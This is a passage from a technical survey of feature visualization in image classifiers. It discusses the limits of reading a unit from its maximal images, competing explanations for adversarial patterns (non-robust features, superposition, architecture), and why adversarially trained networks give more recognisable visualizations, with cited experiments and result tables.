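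The row for a known rate shows how an assumption can help. If the observer knows that the one-pixel unit never changes faster than *L* = 1, the two extremes determine the whole function, because only *f*(*x*) = *x* can get from 0 at black to 1 at white. At *L* = 2, the paper's pair of functions is already possible and nothing is guaranteed. Ordinary classifiers have a much larger *L*. The panda example implies an *L* of at least 80, since a change of 0.007 per pixel value raised the probability of "gibbon" by at least 57 percentage points. A smaller *L* is associated with more robustness to attack, so robust networks might be easier to interpret.

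The row for weighted sums is the most surprising, since a weighted sum is about the simplest thing a unit can compute. Consider two units that look at two pixels:

$$u = 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1, \qquad v = 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9.$$

*u* and *v* are both highest, at 1, when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and both lowest, at 0, when the colours are the other way round. But if both pixels are white, *u* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.1. The extreme images show the sign of each weight but not its size.

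This failure comes from letting every pixel reach pure black or white. It disappears if the image's overall magnitude is fixed instead, as in the work of Erhan's team, because the best image then shows the sizes of the weights too. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a regularizer could make prediction reliable in this case. So a constraint on the image can make the maximum more informative, at least for very simple units, as well as making the picture look nicer.

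### Worst cases and trained networks

These worst-case theorems prove that a misleading twin exists for almost any unit, but not that training would ever produce it. A researcher who visualizes a real network wants to know how often its units behave like *f* and how often like *g*, which the theorems don't show.

The row for trained networks rests on the weak assumption that the function minimises the average loss on some data. In the proof, this data consists of uniformly random inputs, with labels chosen so that *f*′ minimises the loss. The proof doesn't involve photographs, so it can't show that training on ImageNet would produce a unit like *f*′.

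The error also covers every possible image, including static that no camera would record. A decoder could be right about every photograph and still fail by this standard. The researchers say they could prove similar results for average errors, but with constants that depend on the number of pixel values. With 150,528 pixel values, such a guarantee might be very weak.

Geirhos and colleagues themselves address the worst-case objection, arguing that their counterexamples are numerous and are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. But they concede that some may be more likely than others for a given set of training data. Finding out how likely would require a much better understanding of what ordinary training produces, and they leave this as an open problem. They also showed that engineers can build networks whose visualizations are unrelated to their behaviour on natural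 images, so the bad cases aren't purely hypothetical.

Feature visualization has also worked on networks that nobody has tampered with. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 respond to photographs and drawings much as their visualizations suggest. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, every ascent for the face region produced something face-like, even though a function with the same maximum could in principle have ignored real faces. However, the clearest face did not have the highest activation. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing among several runs by eye, which gives a clearer image but brings back the risk of seeing what one expects.

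Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why Theorem 2 is compatible with the experiments in which people predicted a unit's responses well above chance. The experiments used an easier task, with one photograph from each end of the unit's range instead of arbitrary images. More importantly, the theorem allows a decoder, such as a human observer, to suit a particular unit. But for each unit that the observer reads correctly, there is another possible unit with the same visualization that the observer would read wrongly. They say they know of no way to tell in advance which of the two units one is looking at.

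This account is consistent, but the problem it describes may never matter in practice. If training on photographs rarely produces the second kind of unit, which would mislead an observer, the observer can still be right most of the time. Experiments with randomly chosen units test this, and on InceptionV1 the results suggest that people's interpretations of the pictures match the units' actual behaviour better than chance, though often not by much.

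The theory also applies to dataset examples, because two simple functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and differ greatly nearby. In the worst case, photographs are no more reliable than optimised images, but in practice people predict a unit's responses better with photographs. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to which method is more useful. It does show that any method that displays only a unit's extremes relies on an unstated assumption about how the unit responds in between.

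A researcher can replace some of that assumption with measurements. Running the unit once at *x* = 0.9 is enough to tell *f* from *g*. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. They proved that some popular ones can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, and found that running the model many times can work better once the question is precise. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than confirm, and always combining it with other methods. They also suggest building networks with more structure, such as more linear ones, so that a maximum reveals more about the rest of the function.

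## Explaining the patterns that photographs lack

Even a carefully regularized visualization usually contains something that people can't see in photographs, such as faint static or a tangle of unrelated fragments. Researchers have proposed explanations for similar patterns in adversarial examples, and three of them are relevant to visualizations. The patterns may occur in photographs, but too faintly for people to see. They may result from the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. Or they may come from the network's architecture, regardless of what the network has learned. Almost all the evidence comes from adversarial attacks, so extending it to visualizations is partly guesswork.

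### Patterns too faint to see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks work because networks have learned something true about their data. They call any function *f* that turns an image into a number a feature. Suppose there are two classes, with a label *y* of +1 or −1, and *f* averages zero over the data. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

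$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives when an attacker changes every image in the most damaging way allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y f(x + \delta)\right] > 0,$$

where Δ is the set of allowed changes. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose every photograph of a cat contained a ripple of one brightness level, and every photograph of a dog contained the same ripple with light and dark swapped. Nobody could see it, but a network that added it up over thousands of pixels could tell cats from dogs almost perfectly. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by two levels could turn the cat ripple into the dog ripple. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour visible features such as ears over the ripple.

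To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a new class and made a small adversarial change so that the classifier assigned the photograph to it.
3. They relabelled the altered photograph with the new class. To a person, the result was simply a mislabelled picture, such as a dog with the label "frog".
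4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

In one version they picked the new class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that, for example, labelled all dogs as "frogs". They repeated the experiment on nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
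|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The fixed rule gives lower accuracy than random classes, but the result is more convincing. When the new class is random, the attack might add faint traces of that class's visible features, and the new classifier could learn from them. Under the fixed rule, every picture labelled "frog" plainly shows a dog, so a classifier that relied on visible content would call real dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% accuracy means that the invisible changes contained something that also distinguishes real frogs.

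Different networks seem to learn similar features of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

If this explanation is right, some adversarial structure is part of a network's natural behaviour. A visualization that showed the ripple would be accurate, even though it looked like noise. Ilyas and colleagues cite *Feature Visualization* among the methods that hide predictive features by requiring explanations to look a certain way. They conclude that an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network while the network relies on such features.

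One of their supplementary experiments is closer to feature visualization because it starts from noise. For each training photograph, they adjusted a noise image for 10,000 steps until it produced similar activations in the classifier's last hidden layer. The resulting images didn't resemble the photographs, but a new classifier trained on them, with the photographs' labels, correctly classified 45.6% of real test photographs. A small adversarial attack reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, which suggests that it had learned mainly non-robust features.

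An image that starts from noise and looks meaningless can still contain information about natural data. But matching a whole layer copies far more from each photograph than maximising one unit would, so a visualization may contain much less of such information.

Fine detail can also be informative. Commenters on the paper trained networks on only the fine detail of photographs, which looks meaningless to people, and the networks still learned to classify. The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, welcome this as further support in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019).

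### Attacks that carry no useful features

The relabelling experiment shows that some attacks alter useful features, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build attacks that contained no useful features. The method uses ten extra networks with the same design as the target but different random starts, and looks for a small change that minimises

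$$L(f, x, y_{\text{wrong}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y_{\text{right}}).$$

Here *L* is the loss, *f* is the target network and the *f*ᵢ are the other ten. The first term pushes the target towards the wrong class, and the sum keeps the others on the correct class. Altering a feature common to all the networks would raise the sum, so the search avoids such changes.

These attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary ones. But on a freshly trained network, ordinary attacks produced the intended wrong class 52.1% of the time and the new ones only 0.8%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. Training on ordinary attacks gave 23.7% accuracy on clean photographs, while training on the new ones gave 2.5%. The second result is worse than guessing because the classifier had learned what the pictures visibly showed, so it gave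 75.9% of clean photographs the shifted label, for example labelling dogs as frogs.

Nakkiran showed the same thing with a toy problem whose data contain no faint patterns. Each image is all black or all white, apart from a little random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness would resist almost any attack. But Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), then flipped the network's answer on nearly every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the errors.

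Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule out such bugs. They claim that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They also see the result as support for their claim, since a new classifier learned nothing from the attacks that didn't transfer to other networks.

Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on every photograph, for example by adding a term that is zero on photographs and large on slightly altered copies. Every dataset would then have non-robust features, so saying that a dataset has them would mean little. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition is loose, but point out that the experiment is a stricter test. Their new classifier succeeded on clean photographs. If the attack had worked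 on an artificial feature of this kind, it would have changed only the added term, and the classifier would have learned to associate the robust part with the wrong label and failed.

Both kinds of attack therefore exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each is by showing each altered photograph to four other networks trained in the same way as the target. They scored an attack near 0 if the other networks' outputs barely changed, and near 1 if they changed as much as they would between real photographs of the two classes. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8/255. Exploiting bugs apparently takes smaller changes than altering useful features, but gradient ascent mostly alters useful features when the limit is high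 enough to allow it.

The two kinds of attack also respond differently to random transformations. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered photographs, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Attacks made by Nakkiran's method lost it, and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

This may help explain why the transformations in the standard visualization recipe remove some adversarial structure but not all of it. They should be good at removing patterns that depend on one network's quirks but poor at removing non-robust features, since a network trained with random crops learns features that survive cropping. Crawford and colleagues studied class scores on small photographs, and hidden units or images far from any photograph may behave differently. Their results therefore don't establish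 that visualizations, which change far more than 8/255 per pixel, contain hardly any bugs.

### Features that share dimensions

Superposition is another possible explanation for the strange patterns. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use this extra room when each feature is rarely active. The drawback is interference, in which an active feature also looks like a slight activation of the others.

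Here a feature means a direction in a layer's activations that stands for some property of the input. Give each feature *i* a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1 and an activation *a*ᵢ. The activations of the layer are then

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

To find out how active feature *j* is, the next layer can project *h* onto *v*ⱼ. Because *v*ⱼ has length 1, the result is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j (v_j \cdot v_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i (v_j \cdot v_i) = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i (v_j \cdot v_i).$$

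The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the other active features. The interference is zero only if every other active feature is at right angles to *v*ⱼ or their contributions happen to cancel.

Suppose feature *j* represents dog ears, and 200 other features each overlap it by 0.05. A photograph of a kitchen activates four of the 200 at a strength of 0.5, so the reading for dog ears is 4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.1. The network can remove this interference by subtracting, say, 0.2 and replacing negative results with zero. But an image that activates all 200 at a strength of just 0.1 produces a reading of 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.0, even though it contains no ears. This is as high as the reading for a clear pair of dog ears with no interference.

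Overlaps between features seldom add up to much in photographs, because photographs activate few features at once. In a real network, some overlaps are also negative, so their contributions partly cancel. An optimiser can find the combination of features whose contributions all add up.

Gradient ascent on a unit could plausibly find such combinations, although this is an inference from experiments on attacks, not on feature visualizations. The reading rises by 1 for each unit of *a*ⱼ and by 0.05 for each unit of any overlapping feature. If the ascent could adjust every feature independently, a small step of size *η* would increase *a*ⱼ by *η* and each of the other 200 features by 0.05*η*. Dog ears would then add *η* to the reading and the other features would add 200 × 0.05 × 0.05*η* = 0.5*η*, so two-thirds of the early rise would come from dog ears and one-third from interference.

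Later in the ascent, the other 200 features would add more to the reading than the ears. If no feature's activation can exceed 1, the ears can add at most 1, but the other features together can add up to 10. A long ascent would produce an image with recognisable ears, a lot of unrelated material, and a far higher activation than any photograph gives. Many visualizations fit this description, but the resemblance is only suggestive, because an image full of non-robust features would fit it too and real pixels don't control features one at a time.

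Under this explanation, the picture combines natural ingredients in an unnatural way. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to produce inputs unlike natural data, because photographs don't activate features in the combinations whose interference helps the attack. The odd phrases in Thompson and colleagues' optimised prompts may be a readable example of the same effect. The explanation would also account for the unusual activity that Geirhos and colleagues found in the middle layers of InceptionV1, though they did not test for superposition.

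### Tests of the superposition account

The evidence is strongest in toy models, where researchers know every feature and can control how many features share a layer. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct a list of features. As they made the features rarer and superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

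Superposition could explain these patterns, because gradient ascent on one feature would also activate others whose directions overlap with it. If 100 feature directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one direction with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. The direction's overlap with itself is 1, so only a fifth of the early rise in activation would come from the feature itself. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how far superposition causes adversarial examples in practice, and noted that other good explanations don't involve it.

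In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the idea using toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They confirmed that more superposition made the models more vulnerable. Conversely, training the models on adversarial examples reduced superposition. The interference between features was about twice as large in an ordinary model as in a robust one.

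Vulnerability depended on more than the amount of superposition. It dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the robust models often resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition. Opposite pairs may do less harm because an active feature gives its partner a negative value, which the network replaces with zero.

Gorton and Lewis then compared an ordinary version of ResNet18, a real image classifier, with versions trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' activations more accurately with the same number of active features, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They say they can't think of another explanation, but robust training might leave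 activations that vary in fewer ways, which would be easier to reconstruct however the features were arranged.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active, on average, over 100,000 images of each kind:

| Stage of ResNet18 | Photographs | One-step attack | Repeated-step attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Second | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Third | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Last | 126 | 128 | 351 |

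The rise from 126 to 351 fits the idea that attacks work by activating many features at once, but the one-step attack hardly changed the count in the last stage. An autoencoder may also describe unfamiliar activations as a mixture of many features only because it has no better way to do so. The larger gap in the evidence, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, is that they could not vary the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

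In 2026, Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the geometry predicts the attacks themselves. Their simplest network receives evidence for several classes, squeezes it into fewer dimensions with a matrix *W*ₑ, and reads out a score for each class *c* along a direction *w*_c. For an attack of limited total size, the change that best raises class *k* over class *j* is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

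The change to each input therefore depends on how its direction overlaps with the directions of the two classes. The cosine similarity between this prediction and the attacks that PGD found was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Because the network is linear, the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows a closely related gradient with or without superposition. A control experiment is more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested.

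Superposition may also explain why some attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of inputs tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the whole set of inputs followed one pattern of correlations, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Photographs contain many correlations, so attacks that exploit interference could transfer between networks as attacks on non-robust features do.

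For a more realistic test, they trained vision transformers on photographs and narrowed the layer before the class scores. An attack that changed the model's classification from truck to car also raised the "ship" score and lowered the "horse" score, consistent with the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrowed layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. But accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 58.7% with two dimensions, compared to 89.3% with ten.

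Networks without a narrow layer can show the same effect. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, until the activations varied along about 6 dimensions instead of 29. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and in a network with enough dimensions for its features, that may be a weakness other than superposition.

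Interference and non-robust features may also be connected. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) trains toy models to reconstruct 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stand for non-robust features. Models trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, even where ordinary training kept all 100. With fewer features to represent, they had less superposition. Robust training might therefore reduce interference by discarding non-robust features.

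But the setup made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack was limited to 10% of the average input's size. When the features were rarest, that limit was roughly 0.9, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2, so an attack could overwhelm any weak feature. Elimadi notes that the next step is to test the idea on real networks.

### What the architecture can explain

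Some patterns have a simpler cause. Strided convolutions and max pooling produce uneven gradients, which can explain checkerboards that match the spacing of the network's strides, stay fixed to the pixel grid, and look much the same whichever unit one visualizes.

Such patterns seem to be largely separate from the network's use of non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues saw checkerboards when they used AlexNet for style transfer, and compared them to checkerboards that another researcher had found with a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. If both have the same cause, training a network to ignore non-robust features does not remove the checkerboards.

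Architecture can't easily explain a pattern that differs from class to class, or one that can be used to train a network with a different design to recognise real frogs. The training data also matters. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images so that they contained mainly the features a robust network used, then trained a ResNet-50 on them with standard training. Under a small attack, it classified 48.2% of photographs correctly, compared with 4.5% for the same architecture trained on the original images.

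The protection didn't extend to stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. They found that the network had returned to using non-robust features, perhaps because visible features are partly built from faint ones. If so, a visualization may be hard to divide into natural and adversarial parts, because the fur and the faint pattern within it may belong to the same feature.

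Engstrom and colleagues add that architecture may affect which non-robust features a network can learn. Two networks trained on the same photographs could then produce different static, and the static from both could reflect real patterns in the data.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Transfer to another network is the easiest thing to check. A pattern that activates only the network it was made for is probably a quirk of that network. A pattern that also activates the corresponding unit in other networks is harder to interpret, because non-robust features, interference and shared strides could all produce this result. The following observations would separate them better:

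| What a researcher could do | Non-robust feature | Interference | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pattern from photographs that activate the unit | Activation falls | Little change | Little change |
| List the features that the visualization activates | Mostly ones that such photographs also activate | Many weak, unrelated ones | No clear prediction |
| Train a similar network with a wider layer | Pattern remains | Pattern fades if the features spread out | Pattern remains |
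| Replace strides with averaging and retrain | Pattern remains | Pattern remains | Pattern fades |

The relabelling experiment is missing from the table because it would not separate non-robust features from interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new classifier can learn about clean photographs from attacks because the attacks combine pieces of useful computation, even if the combination never occurs. The experiment would still help rule out architecture, since a network can't learn to distinguish between classes from a grid that looks the same for every class.

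Widening a layer may not be a clean test, because a wider network can use the extra dimensions to represent more features instead of spreading out the ones it has. The experiments with weight decay also show that a network may use only a few of its dimensions. Researchers would have to measure how much the features overlap in the trained network before drawing any conclusion.

The list of active features allows a more direct test. A researcher could subtract the contributions of the weak, unrelated features from the layer's activations and measure how much of the unit's activation remained. If interference were responsible, the subtraction would remove most of the unit's activation for the visualization but little of it for a photograph. The test requires a sparse autoencoder that describes the visualization's activations accurately, and one trained only on photographs may not.

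The most direct way to test whether the pattern is natural is to remove it from photographs, because photographs are the inputs the network was built for. Blurring would also weaken visible edges, so a better comparison would remove the visualization's faint pattern from one set of photographs and an equally strong random pattern from another. If the unit responded less only to the first set, the pattern would be part of what it detects in ordinary photographs, even if it looked like noise.

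## Visualizing networks trained to resist adversarial examples

Researchers can also train the network to ignore changes too small for people to notice, so that gradient ascent can't use them to raise an activation. Gradient ascent on such a robust network produces recognisable images with few or no regularizers. But robust training changes what a network learns, so the images may reveal little about the ordinary network that people use.

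### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that make the average loss low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low after an attacker has changed every image in the most damaging way allowed:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. Solving the inner maximisation exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so training approximates it by running a few steps of PGD on each image with the weights fixed. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Each weight update needs a new attack, so training with seven attack steps takes about eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

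A small change *δ* to the input raises the loss by about ∇*L* · *δ*. If the attacker can make a change of total size *ε*, the most damaging one points along the gradient and raises the loss by about *ε*‖∇*L*‖. Minimising this worst-case loss therefore favours weights that make the gradient small, except where a steep response improves accuracy by more than the attacker can reduce it.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, worked out which responses survive in an artificial problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One input matches the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other inputs are weakly related to the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each with a mean of 0.04 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them has the same sign as the label 51.6% of the time, but their average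 does more than 99.9% of the time.

An ordinary classifier therefore relies on the weak inputs. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.08 reverses the sign of their average, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. A weight of size *w* on a weak input adds 0.04*w* to the correct answer's lead on average, but lets the attacker subtract 0.08*w* from it. Adversarial training sets these weights to zero and keeps only the reliable input. The resulting classifier is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

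The weak inputs are non-robust features, and the loss of accuracy is unavoidable in this problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on it can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. Real networks show a similar trade-off:

| Training images | Ordinary network: accuracy on photographs / under attack | Robust network: accuracy on photographs / under attack |
|---|---|---|
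| CIFAR-10 | 92.20% / 0.00% | 79.57% / 41.93% |
| Nine groups of ImageNet animals | 98.01% / 4.74% | 92.39% / 81.91% |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 76.13% / 0.13% | 57.90% / 35.16% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are from Tsipras's team, who let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The ImageNet figures are from *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). That paper limited the total size of the change to 3, which is about two brightness levels per value when spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

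### Plain ascent on robust networks

Tsipras and colleagues first noticed the effect on images when they attacked robust networks with much larger changes than those used in training. For the ImageNet animals, they trained with total changes of up to 1 and then attacked with changes of up to 40. The adversarial examples for an ordinary network looked like noisy copies of the original photographs, while those for a robust network often looked like pictures of another class. At ordinary photographs, the robust network's gradients followed visible edges, while the ordinary network's looked like noise. Tsipras's team described these experiments as exploratory.

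Engstrom's team applied the idea to feature visualization by maximising single units in the last hidden layer of a robust ResNet-50, using 200 steps of size 1 and no regularizer. They limited the total change to 1,000, which had no practical effect because an all-black image and an all-white one are only 388 apart. Each unit gave a consistent, recognisable pattern whether the ascent started from noise or from a photograph. For two units chosen at random, the photographs that activated each unit most contained the same pattern that the ascent had produced.

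The same ascent on an ordinary ResNet-50 produced abstract patterns or something close to the starting image. Random shifts and rotations improved the pictures from an ordinary VGG16, but Engstrom and colleagues, judging by eye, still found them much harder to recognise than the robust network's.

When no regularizer is used, the fur in a picture cannot come from one. Human preferences still affect the picture, because researchers choose the set Δ to contain changes that people overlook. Engstrom and colleagues accordingly describe robust training as a prior on the features a network learns. A regularizer applies human preferences only to the picture, whereas robust training applies them to the network too, so the picture can accurately show a network that people have deliberately made more like themselves.

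In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used robust classifiers to generate whole images. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of its photographs, drew a blurry starting image from that distribution, and ran PGD towards the class. They evaluated the results with two standard measures. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and the labels are varied. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is low when the images produce activations similar to those from real photographs.

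On ImageNet, their images had an Inception Score of 259.0, higher than the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But their FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar's team suggest that the Inception Score was high because the images are "essentially adversarial examples", which often transfer to other networks. Evidently, an image can look like its class even when it is made the way an adversarial example is. The classifier used to make these images was only 45% accurate, so a network doesn't have to classify well to produce realistic images. Some of the realism may come from the starting images, which already had typical colours and layouts.

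One of the failures is useful for interpretation. Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn horses into zebras with a robust classifier trained only on those two animals. One version gave poor results, apparently because the classifier had learned to rely on the background. Failing to draw stripes is a flaw in an image generator, but a researcher studying the classifier would want to know that it didn't need them to tell the animals apart.

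*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, notes that claims about robust networks being closer to human vision rested mostly on visualizations. Stronger evidence came later from the prediction test by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which visualizations from a robust ResNet-50 were more useful than those from an ordinary one.

*Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports that the effect extends beyond classifiers to networks that label every pixel of an image. Making only the first part of such a network robust improved its accuracy under attack, but by less than training the whole network to be robust did.

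### Why the gradients follow visible features

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Photographs occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images. Any change to a photograph has a part along the surface, which leads to other natural images, and a part at right angles to it, which leads away from them. The paper calls a network off-manifold robust if its output responds less to the second part than to the first.

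For very small changes, this property is equivalent to having a gradient that lies along the surface. Suppose *u* is random noise whose components are independent and have variance *σ*². The output changes by about ∇*f* · *u*, so the average squared change is *σ*²‖∇*f*‖². If only the right-angled part of the noise, *u*⊥, is added, the same calculation gives *σ*²‖∇⊥*f*‖², where ∇⊥*f* is the part of the gradient at right angles to the surface. Therefore

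$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_\perp)-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \approx \frac{\lVert \nabla_\perp f \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}.$$

The left side measures how much of the network's sensitivity is to unnatural changes. The right side is the share of the squared gradient that points away from natural images.

In an ordinary network, a large share of the squared gradient points away from the surface of natural images, because few of the input's dimensions lie along that surface. For example, a small photograph might have 3,072 dimensions, with about 10 along the surface, in line with the estimate by Salvatore and colleagues. If the network is equally sensitive in every dimension, 99.7% of the squared gradient points away from the surface. If training makes the slopes at right angles to the surface 100 times smaller and leaves the others unchanged, the share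 falls to about 3%.

Adversarial training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of direction, so it isn't obvious why it should have this effect. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference arises because the network is also trained to classify photographs correctly. It needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog. Sensitivity at right angles to the surface doesn't help it classify photographs, so training can reduce that sensitivity without making the network less accurate on them.

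They tested this on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of robust training at different strengths. They estimated the surface with a second network that learned to compress and reconstruct photographs. As robust training became stronger, the networks first lost sensitivity to unnatural changes, while their sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

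Researchers measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with the directions in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more typical of its class. The similarity peaked at intermediate strengths of adversarial training and then declined, so the most robust network available will not necessarily produce the clearest visualizations.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must produce this pattern. Their account also seems to conflict with the idea of non-robust features, which help networks classify photographs, so that giving them up reduces accuracy. Part of the conflict may come from how the experiment estimates the surface. It uses a network that compresses photographs, which is likely to discard patterns too faint to see. The experiment would then count those patterns as unnatural even if they helped with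 classification.

The equivalence also holds only for tiny changes to photographs. Most visualizations start from noise, far from the surface, so the equivalence alone cannot explain why the ascent works there. Engstrom's team found that training against small changes affected their networks' behaviour well outside the range of the attack, but this finding does not explain why. According to Gorton and Lewis, robust networks also seem to have less superposition, which might help because an ascent would then activate fewer unrelated features.

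### Training for clear gradients directly

If robustness makes gradients look meaningful, does the reverse hold as well? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without using any adversarial examples in training. They added a term to the ordinary loss that rewards the gradient of each class score for pointing in a chosen direction:

$$L(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{c} \left(1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g_c(x)\right)\right).$$

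Here *f*_c is the score for class *c*, *g*_c(*x*) is the chosen direction, and *λ* sets the strength of the reward. In the simplest version, *g*_c points from the current image towards one arbitrary photograph of class *c*. The most sophisticated version uses a diffusion model. It takes the direction that makes the image more typical of class *c* and subtracts the direction that makes it more typical of images in general, leaving only the part specific to the class.

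The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, followed by accuracy under an attack with a total change of up to 0.5.

| Training | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% / 0.00% | 80.51% / 0.87% |
| Gradients towards one photograph per class | 79.46% / 46.63% | 78.06% / 15.47% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% / 55.39% | 85.75% / 61.02% |
| Adversarial training | 86.79% / 60.82% | 72.81% / 42.99% |

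Training the gradients clearly made the networks more robust, and a larger *λ* gave both more recognisable images and more robustness. For the transformer, the diffusion version beat adversarial training on both kinds of accuracy and gave clearer images. It even beat ordinary training on unaltered photographs, so the usual loss of accuracy doesn't always occur, perhaps because transformers overfit such a small dataset without additional constraints.

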